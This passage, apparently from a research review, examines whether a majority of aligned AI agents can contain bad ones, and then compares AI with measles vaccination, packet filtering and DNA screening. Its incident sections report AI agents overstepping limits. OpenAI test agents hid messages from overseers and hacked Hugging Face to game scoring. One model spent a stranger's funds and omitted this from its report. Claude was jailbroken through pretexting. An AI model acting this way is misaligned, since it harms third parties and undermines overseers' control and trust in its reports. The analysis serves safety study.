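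The researchers then started some groups with every agent already agreed on one letter, and added agents that always chose the other. With one model, these agents needed to make up just 2 per cent of the group, or one agent in 48, to convert all the rest. With another model, they needed a majority of 67 per cent. Groups running a third model abandoned one of the two letters even without such agents, because the model so strongly favoured the other. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

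A convention can also be easy to replace with one rival but hard to replace with another. *Indirect Tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) combined experiments on groups of agents with a mathematical model of large populations. With one DeepSeek AI model, a minority of 3 per cent could replace one convention with another, but changing it back took more than 63 per cent. Some changes that were impossible in one step became possible through an intermediate convention, but fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate convention needed less total effort than the direct change.

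In these experiments, any agent could meet any other, but real agents mostly deal with a limited set of partners, and some have far more partners than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes Consensus and Vulnerability in LLM Populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents. Because running that many live models would have been too expensive, they used records of how each of four models chooses after every possible sequence of recent encounters.

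On the most uneven network, stubborn agents placed at random needed to make up 16 per cent of the population in the median case. They needed only 3 per cent in the best-connected positions and 35 per cent in the worst-connected ones. About 260 well-placed agents could therefore have the same effect as 1,600 placed at random. For most of the models, networks were easier to convert than fully mixed groups, although one model showed the opposite in one direction. Results also varied widely around the median. In 27 cases, the stubborn agents had to make up at least 95 per cent of the population, and in 15 others the original convention collapsed without them.

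An agent's position can matter more than the size of its side, so counting the agents on each side can be misleading. If one company's assistant handles requests for millions of other agents, its good behaviour protects more people than that of a thousand isolated agents, and its failure would do more harm.

But these agents are choosing between words or letters, and it makes no difference to them which one they settle on as long as they match. By contrast, a bank's fraud detector gains nothing by agreeing with a fraudster, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has been given a reason not to go along with others. The experiments are more relevant to cases in which agents do better by doing what others do, such as adopting a shared technical standard. Even there, stubbornness is not always harmful, because a committed minority of careful agents could overturn a careless convention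 in the same way.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models "still unreliable" because the agents behave inconsistently and have biases of their own. This is a stronger objection to using them as stand-ins for people than to studying AI agents themselves. But the thresholds vary so much between models that one model's threshold is a poor guide to another's.

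### A greedy member and a shared resource

Agents in a shared environment can also harm one another without changing anybody's mind. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Cooperate or Collapse* using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, several AI agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. The other versions apply the same mathematics to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

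Suppose four agents share the lake and can safely take a total of 50 tons a month, or about 12 each. If one agent takes 24 and the others stay at 12, the catch is 60. The stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third. The agents then try to catch more than the lake contains, and the fishery collapses. The three moderate agents could prevent this by each cutting their catch from 12 tons to 8, for a total of 48. So the majority can offset a greedy agent only if they notice in time and accept a third less, and they can't offset an agent that empties the lake at once.

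Piatti and colleagues had four agents running GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models they tested, fish together for three months, then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit. The fish stock survived the full year in eight of 15 runs (53.3 per cent) without the newcomer and five of 15 (33.3 per cent) with it. That difference could easily be chance, although the average agent's catch also fell by almost half. In one successful run, the newcomer caught a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

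*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect with newer models. It compared groups of four cooperative agents with groups in which one agent was uncooperative, planned its behaviour in advance and revised the plan as the others responded. When all four cooperated, groups running GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini always preserved the resource for the full 12 rounds. With one uncooperative member, the survival rate fell to 20 per cent for GPT-5-mini and to zero for GPT-4.1-mini.

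These figures are averages over six kinds of bad behaviour, which had different effects. Open greed usually destroyed the resource fastest, while an agent that lied about its intentions let the group last longer. An agent that punished others for taking too much did the least harm. Several other models often ruined the resource even when nobody had told them to be uncooperative, so a majority must be competent as well as well-meaning.

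One bad member in four is a large share, and GovSim gives the others few ways to respond. They can argue and take less themselves, but they can't expel the offender, fine it or call the police. The experiments show how vulnerable cooperation is without such powers, but societies that have them may be less vulnerable. A test with one uncooperative agent among 100 would also be useful, because it would be closer to the world the optimists describe.

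The result may be different again if the greedy agent has more power than the others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) simulates groups with one dominant agent. In some of the simulations, the resource collapsed before any other agent had taken more than a fair share. Even perfect restraint by a majority cannot protect the resource if the majority controls too little of it.

### Imitation in larger groups

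Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256 agents. They asked three small commercial models to write strategies for games, telling the model each time to be either collective-minded or selfish, and then had it turn each strategy into a program. This let them run hundreds of players in any mixture with little compute.

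In a public-goods game, groups using strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did well until the share of collective-minded strategies fell to around 40 per cent. But a strategy's label was not a reliable guide to its results. Groups using strategies by a third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did fairly well in this game even when all the strategies were labelled selfish. In a game about a shared resource, groups of 64 using Gemini's strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare, even when all the strategies were collective-minded.

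Willis and colleagues then let the mixture change. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant, who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the groups achieved the following welfare, where 100 per cent is the best possible total and 0 the worst:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
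| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, only 9 to 19 per cent of users still had a collective-minded assistant at the end. Size matters because the public-goods game doubles each contributed point and shares it equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but about 0.03 points in a group of 64. Small groups of cooperators can also do visibly better than other groups, so people copy them. In a large group, a selfish member almost always earns more than its cooperators.

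The users in this simulation mean no harm and only want an assistant that performs well. But as they switch to whatever earns more, the majority of cooperators disappears, even though it would have been large enough if it had stayed together. Conditional cooperators face the same danger, though from reacting to other people's selfishness rather than from seeking profit.

The simulation leaves out most of what keeps people cooperative. The players are anonymous, can't talk to one another and can't punish anyone. In GovSim, communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and Fehr and Gächter found that punishment greatly raised people's contributions. Willis and colleagues present their results as a sign of risk, not a forecast, and recommend giving agents reputations, letting them communicate and limiting what they can do.

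### Faulty members of a team

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work on the same job. For example, one agent writes a program and another checks it. An agent that makes mistakes can spoil the work of the others. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compares how teams with different structures performed when one or more members were faulty. Accuracy fell least in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer before choosing. It fell almost twice as much in teams of equals, and more than four times as much in chains where each agent passes its work to the next.

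A hospital could apply this result by having three agents check a drug dose independently and a fourth compare their answers. One faulty agent would then be less likely to harm a patient than if the agents worked in a chain. This protection depends on the agents making different mistakes, and three copies of the same model may all misread the same prescription.

The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, on tasks with checkable answers. Newer models may be better at catching one another's errors, or at making errors that look convincing. Whether a hierarchy makes a group of mostly good agents safer also depends a good deal on which agent is bad. A supervisor protects the team from a faulty subordinate, but a faulty supervisor can overrule everyone below it, just as a few well-connected agents could convert Passaro and colleagues' networks.

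### Aligned systems that do harm together

All these experiments include either agents that someone made selfish, stubborn or faulty, or conditions that reward selfishness. Some researchers think a group of AI systems could cause harm even if every system in it were aligned. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) writes that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a guarantee that each system behaves as intended does not guarantee what the systems will do together or how their combined actions will affect society.

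One example concerns institutions that depend on paperwork being tiresome. Suppose a planning office can handle 10,000 applications a month and receives 8,000. If AI makes applications almost effortless to write and everyone submits five instead of one, the office receives 40,000 and comes to a standstill. No applicant means harm, and every assistant does exactly what its user asked without doing anything a safeguard would normally block. Adding more well-meaning users makes the problem worse.

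Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents organising medical aid after an earthquake. A charity's agent aims to send help where people need it most, two governments' agents prioritise their own citizens, and a transport company's agent tries to keep costs down. Although all of them aim to deliver aid and each may be perfectly faithful to its owner, they could agree on a plan that is efficient and suits the most powerful parties but leaves out the people in greatest need. The example is hypothetical and does not measure how often this would happen.

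Großmann gives some evidence from experiments. In one, researchers built teams from models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written ethical principles. The teams achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions scored worse on the ethical principles. In another, agents that each had a default opinion shifted together to the opposite one because they tended to conform. Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so they may have had hidden faults that group work exposed rather than caused.

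The same doubt applies to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One of them recognised that the attack was outside its intended task, but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". This looks like the pressure to conform that the experiments deliberately create. But an agent that knowingly exceeds its task is already misaligned, so the episode isn't an example of aligned agents forming a misaligned group.

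Optimists can reply that people have always had this problem. Honest drivers cause traffic jams and careful savers can start a run on a bank, and societies manage these problems with rules such as tolls and deposit insurance. The planning office could charge a small fee or accept one application per person. This is a good reply if the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice it and change the rules, but it is less convincing if millions of agents act within minutes or if the people who profit from the old rules can block new ones. In either case, the majority has to organise the remedy, because aligning each assistant with its user will not provide it.

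## Incidents of misuse and of accidents at careful developers

Documented harm from capable AI systems includes both deliberate misuse and accidents at companies that were trying to be careful and had adopted alignment techniques. The accidents are harder for optimists to explain.

### Espionage with a commercial model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

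People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of work, one person could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once. Review was necessary because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

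Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests and monitored how customers used it. The attackers got past the training by posing as employees of security firms and by giving Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A hospital testing its own network would make similar requests, so a model that cannot check who is asking will sometimes help the wrong person.

The monitoring worked better. Anthropic noticed the group's sustained activity and over the next ten days closed the group's accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This fits Barak's view that detection matters more than refusal, but Anthropic could detect the group only because the group was using Anthropic's service, and by then the attackers had already stolen data. Anthropic has not named the victims or estimated what the theft cost them.

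Anthropic argues that it should keep releasing such models because the same abilities are crucial for defence, and LeCun would probably agree. In this case, Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence, but this was after the intrusions had happened.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The misuse of Grok, xAI's assistant, required no skill and involved far more people. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X, the social network xAI owned, asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

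The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not separate altered photographs from pictures of invented people, so the number of real victims is unknown.

xAI's rules prohibited pornographic images of real people, but Grok's safeguards enforced them poorly, and the company had offered a "spicy" mode for adult material. Most of the pressure to stop came from victims, journalists and governments. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, though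 Reuters reporters were still able to obtain sexualised images weeks later.

Stricter rules at other companies did not protect the women in these pictures, since anyone who wanted such an image could use Grok. The case also shows that some kinds of harm require little malice. Many of the users probably thought of the images as a joke, and some of them might well be honest in other situations.

### Misuse that developers found in 2026

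OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes cases of misuse including romance scams and covert attempts to influence public opinion. A summary, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that people who misuse AI usually combine it with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models in one operation. A scammer might write love letters with one company's model and translate them with another's, so neither company would see the whole fraud and each might see nothing suspicious.

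Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks or its investigators had found them. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 per cent of these accounts, or about 560, had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise the work that AI does for them, rather than by their technical skill.

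Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The security news site CyberScoop mentions a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for turning software flaws into attacks, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds cases connected with Iran and Yemen. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models.

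Anthropic says lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, the radio station WDBO reported. At least in computing, this supports Amodei's worry that AI will give the ability to cause harm to people who otherwise have only the motive. Anthropic also blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Those cases are harder to interpret because much of this research also has medical uses, and nobody can tell what the users would have done with the answers.

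### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, but models from all three have broken into other organisations' computers. The largest of these incidents began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

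*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. METR found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks made impossible by unintended faults in the test. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they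 had obtained the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained passwords and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents running an unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers.

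The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face a day later.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the people who later handled security incidents did not understand what was happening. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a run of the same test, and they decided they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July, and by the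 next day agents had built a new message board.

OpenAI also had safeguards that might have prevented the attack. It later found that the instructions and software that accompany its models in ChatGPT can make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI used neither safeguard in the July test, partly because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

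Even with these safeguards, testing on this scale would carry some risk, because small chances add up across many agents. If, for illustration, each of 20,000 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an attack, a safeguard that cut that chance a hundredfold would still leave an 18 per cent chance of at least one attack. In July, other agents quickly copied what one agent had discovered, so a single failure could also spread.

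Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued without them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a small minority. The others did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI had given them separate tasks and had not asked them to watch one another. Many good AIs can stop the occasional bad one, as Altman hopes, only if somebody gives them that job and the information and power to do it.

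### Breaches by other developers' models

After the Hugging Face attack, other developers also disclosed break-ins. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists these cases:

- **Anthropic** announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. It had told them to find a secret on a fictional network, but the testing environment had a connection to the real internet.
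- **Meta** confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.
- **Google** confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, using passwords that it had guessed or found in public.

Anthropic's model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, as SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports. The model then used passwords the package had exposed to enter a security company's network. Meta's model changed its victim's internal systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

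Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models broke out. It said Meta's case involved the same problem with the testing environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Hiring a specialist is sensible, but when several careful companies hire the same one, a single mistake can affect them all.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions during evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 had a simulated network to attack, but it invented identities to pressure a real person into accepting malware. Anthropic found in its review that the model was very difficult to divert, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely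 to behave like this.

The Australian case became public more than three months after it happened. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after a call with Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI said its models had taken actions that the company had not intended.

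More cases came to light as the companies searched their records. By 26 September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, described OpenAI models whose task was to look up public data but which broke into live systems and took non-public records. Another model ran out of funds for a programming task, spent test currency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report.

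Accidents of this kind no longer happen only at large companies. In late October 2026, an AI tool for finding flaws left its test environment while a security researcher was testing it, and broke into WorkOS, an American technology company. The tool copied customers' contact details and parts of their correspondence, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). WorkOS had left an old internal application open to the internet, and took five days to notice the break-in. The researcher came forward and said that it was an accident and that they had deleted the data.

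### Good intentions and bad results

Optimists can object that these accidents do not test their claim, because it assumes that alignment techniques work. OpenAI's training had rewarded some forms of cheating, so the research model was not well aligned. This is a fair reason not to treat the attack as proof that a majority with good techniques would fail.

The failures were also organizational. OpenAI had safeguards that worked much better than the ones it used in the test, and staff who saw the warnings underestimated them. A company has to decide whether to adopt a technique for every model, test and contractor, and it may get this right for its customers but wrong in its own laboratory. Most of these accidents also happened during safety testing, which careful developers do more of. Developers remove safeguards during testing to find out what a model can do, so mistakes in isolating the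 model matter most then.

The companies bore some of the burden, through the pauses described earlier and repairs to their systems. Hugging Face, the Australian government and the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not agreed to take part in a test. They had to rely on their own defences, however well the developers meant.

### Reasons for optimism

Serious incidents are rare compared with ordinary use. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants every week, mostly for writing, programming and looking things up. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find its three break-ins, a rate of about one in 47,000, even though these were tests of hacking. These figures support the optimists if AI's benefits only have to exceed its harms.

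The developers also caught much of the misuse themselves. Anthropic stopped GTG-1002, closed hundreds of other accounts and shared what it had learned. Hugging Face contained an attack by hundreds of agents. Its chief executive, Delangue, did not think OpenAI had acted maliciously, and the two companies cooperated once they knew what had happened. Good actors will find it easier to work together after an accident than to stop somebody who wants to keep attacking.

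Nobody has publicly documented a terrorist attack in which AI supplied the means to kill large numbers of people. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, and for most of that time models could give would-be attackers much less help than they can now. Even if the risk were 10 per cent a year, the chance of four years without an attack would be 66 per cent.

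### What the records leave out

Developers decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September collection are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse", so the collection can't show how common each kind of misuse is. The company also says it disrupted every operation it describes, but the collection necessarily leaves out any operations it didn't detect. A rise in the number of banned accounts could mean that misuse is growing or that detection has improved.

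Companies also have reasons to present themselves as vigilant and their competitors as thieves, and less reason to publicise their own accidents quickly. Google confirmed its break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, and Australians learned about the Medicare portal from their prime minister.

METR's investigation shows that outsiders can help but still depend heavily on the company. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says the report notes every important removal. METR also admits that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging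 other companies from inviting investigators.

Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the damage from the investigation. The claim that better monitoring would have caught the agents in time therefore comes only from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July and before METR published its own findings, asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the results.

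Better logs would not show what people do with models they run on their own computers. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack by an agent running a DeepSeek model whose refusals somebody had bypassed. If the attacker was using a downloaded copy, no AI company could have seen the requests. The security firm Malbear Labs learned of the attack through an exposed directory, and the claims about the victim remain unconfirmed. *BOSSAI*, by the security firm Acronis, describes a single operator who used twelve AI agents against organisations in eleven countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

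Both firms work in an industry that benefits when people fear such attacks, but they can sometimes see evidence that AI companies cannot. They still depend partly on attackers' mistakes. An attacker who leaves no directory exposed and targets an organisation that keeps poor records may never be counted, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

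## Other technologies in which most users adopted a safeguard

Records of AI misuse cover only a few years, but some older technologies have had safeguards for decades. For several of these, a large majority of users adopted the safeguard but some did not, and the results depended on more than the size of the majority.

### Measles vaccination

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its *basic reproduction number*, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects only

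R0 × (1 − p)

other people on average. An outbreak dies out when this number is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for p gives the *herd-immunity threshold*:

p = 1 − 1/R0

*An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models* derives the threshold in the same way for COVID-19 in New York City. For measles, the traditional range for R0 is 12 to 18, so the threshold is between about 92 and 94 per cent.

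Suppose a disease has an R0 of 15 and ten infected travellers arrive in a country where 94 per cent of people are immune. They infect nine others, who infect about eight more, and the outbreak ends after roughly 100 cases. If only 90 per cent were immune, the ten travellers would infect 15 people, those 15 would infect 22 or 23, and the outbreak would keep growing. Above the threshold, the immune majority also protects babies too young for the vaccine and people who refuse it.

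Vaccination rates have to be higher than the herd immunity threshold because no vaccine works for everyone. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* therefore divides the threshold by the vaccine's effectiveness. If a measles vaccine protects 97 per cent of those who receive it and R0 is 15, 96.2 per cent of people must be vaccinated instead of 93.3 per cent.

In 2019, some regions were near the herd immunity threshold for measles and others were well below it. *Vaccination Coverage for Routine Vaccines and Herd Immunity Levels against Measles* estimates that vaccines protected 93.7 per cent of people in the World Health Organization's European region and 91.8 per cent in the Americas. Africa and the Western Pacific fell short of the 90 per cent needed even for an R0 of 10. Countries reported about 870,000 measles cases that year, the most since 1996.

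The threshold also varies from place to place. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* used 172 blood-test surveys from 57 countries, and fewer than 13 per cent of them gave a central estimate of R0 between 12 and 18. People also don't mix at random, so a country where 95 per cent are immune may contain a school where only 70 per cent are. With an R0 of 15, one case there would infect four or five others. A human attacker can look for the equivalent weak spot rather than reach it by chance, as measles does.

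### Forged addresses on the internet

Each packet of data sent over the internet carries its sender's address, which the sender can forge. In a *reflection attack*, someone sends small requests to many servers under the victim's address, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. *Your Router is My Prober* (2022) mentions a 2020 attack on Amazon Web Services that reached 2.3 terabits per second, a record at the time. If each reply was 50 times as large as the request, the attacker needed to send only 46 gigabits per second.

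Engineers formalised a remedy in 2000. A network's operator knows which addresses belong to the network and can discard outgoing packets that carry any other address. Most operators do this, but the share has barely changed:

- In July 2013, the Internet Society (2013) published an estimate that about 25 per cent of networks allowed forged addresses.
- In the year to August 2019, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the networks they tested did.
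- In 2025, *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) gave figures of 21.4 per cent for the older version of the internet's addressing system and 25.9 per cent for the newer one.

All these figures come from one project, run by the research centre CAIDA, in which volunteers test the networks they use. CAIDA points out that the results represent only those networks. Careful operators may be more likely to have such volunteers as customers, so true adoption could be lower.

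An operator that blocks outgoing packets with forged source addresses spends time and money mainly to protect others. An operator that doesn't block them seldom suffers, because any resulting attack hits someone else and the forged address hides where it came from. CAIDA now sends operators monthly reports of networks that fail its tests. Its report on the Netherlands, *Spoofer Report for NLNOG for Feb 2026* (2026), found no network that had fixed the problem that month and one that had first failed in March 2017. Publicity might still help, since *Source Address Validation* (2023) suggests that customers and business partners could press operators to filter if they knew which ones don't.

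Self-interest does not fully explain why some operators don't filter packets. Operators can also check incoming packets, which protects their own customers, yet *Your Router is My Prober* reports that this filtering is missing much more often. Some operators may not know about the problem or not prioritize it.

Three quarters of networks have adopted a safeguard against forged packets, but attacks that use them continue. Anghel (2026), in *Aliens Among Us*, estimates that nearly half of attacks on the internet's basic traffic-carrying layers involve forged packets. The attacks continue because, as the Internet Society explained in 2013, an attacker does not need many vulnerable networks. Raising adoption from 75 to 95 per cent would leave attackers fewer networks to send from, but one well-connected network might still be enough.

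### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company and have the DNA made for them. This saves them a lot of work, but it could also help someone build a dangerous virus without a sample of it. Many of these companies therefore compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026), members of the main industry consortium, who have agreed to screen orders, hold about 80 per cent of the world market. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly estimates that 20 per cent of orders go unscreened. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Large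 companies handle most orders, and some small ones may screen without advertising it. For a buyer who wants to avoid screening, the number of suppliers that don't screen matters more than their share of the market.

Screening DNA orders protects the public more than the supplier. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who works in the industry, calls the current system largely an honour system and warns that suppliers who skip screening may win the order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. On a $70 order, the cost falls from 20 per cent of the price to less than 2 per cent, so AI could make this safeguard much easier to adopt.

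Experts disagree about whether 80 per cent is enough. Berman argues that screening is a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's security depends on the least regulated country. IFP replies that this overlooks deterrence, and gives the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Fewer than 2 per cent of cars had LoJack, but theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected.

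Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and that the police arrest the buyer after half of the failed attempts. A buyer who chooses suppliers at random and keeps trying until arrested has about a 44 per cent chance of succeeding. If only 30 per cent of suppliers screened, the chance would be 84 per cent. But a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed every time in both cases. Without arrests, a buyer who kept choosing at random would also eventually succeed.

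In IFP's own model, too, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of suppliers screen. The model uses an imagined attacker because researchers have no record of real ones to test it against. IFP's writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. They also admit that present screening is inadequate, and researchers have repeatedly found in tests that it would not reliably stop a determined buyer.

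Governments began to replace the voluntary system in 2026. On 5 November, the White House issued a policy that requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a government laboratory will test the screening systems and that suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

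It does not cover private companies or individuals who take no federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June supporting a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The European Union and New Zealand are considering binding rules, while Britain's guidance is still voluntary. China has about a third of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, so rules in Western countries alone would leave many of them uncovered.

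The American policy may also weaken the uncertainty that IFP's argument depends on. Researchers need to know which suppliers have a certificate, and anyone with that information can guess where screening is less likely. A law that covered every supplier would avoid this problem.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the Stanford biologist Drew Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the government laboratory would have enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that people can obtain dangerous pathogens in other ways, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Sentinel Bio, 2026) adds that more capable AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers update them.

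Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Screening may be part of the reason, but so few people have had both the skill and the desire to try that this is weak evidence of how well screening works.

### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep theirs but must pursue disarmament. In 2025, the treaty had 191 members, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Some other members do not recognise that withdrawal. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

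In 1963, US President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. No country has used one in war since 1945, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained one.

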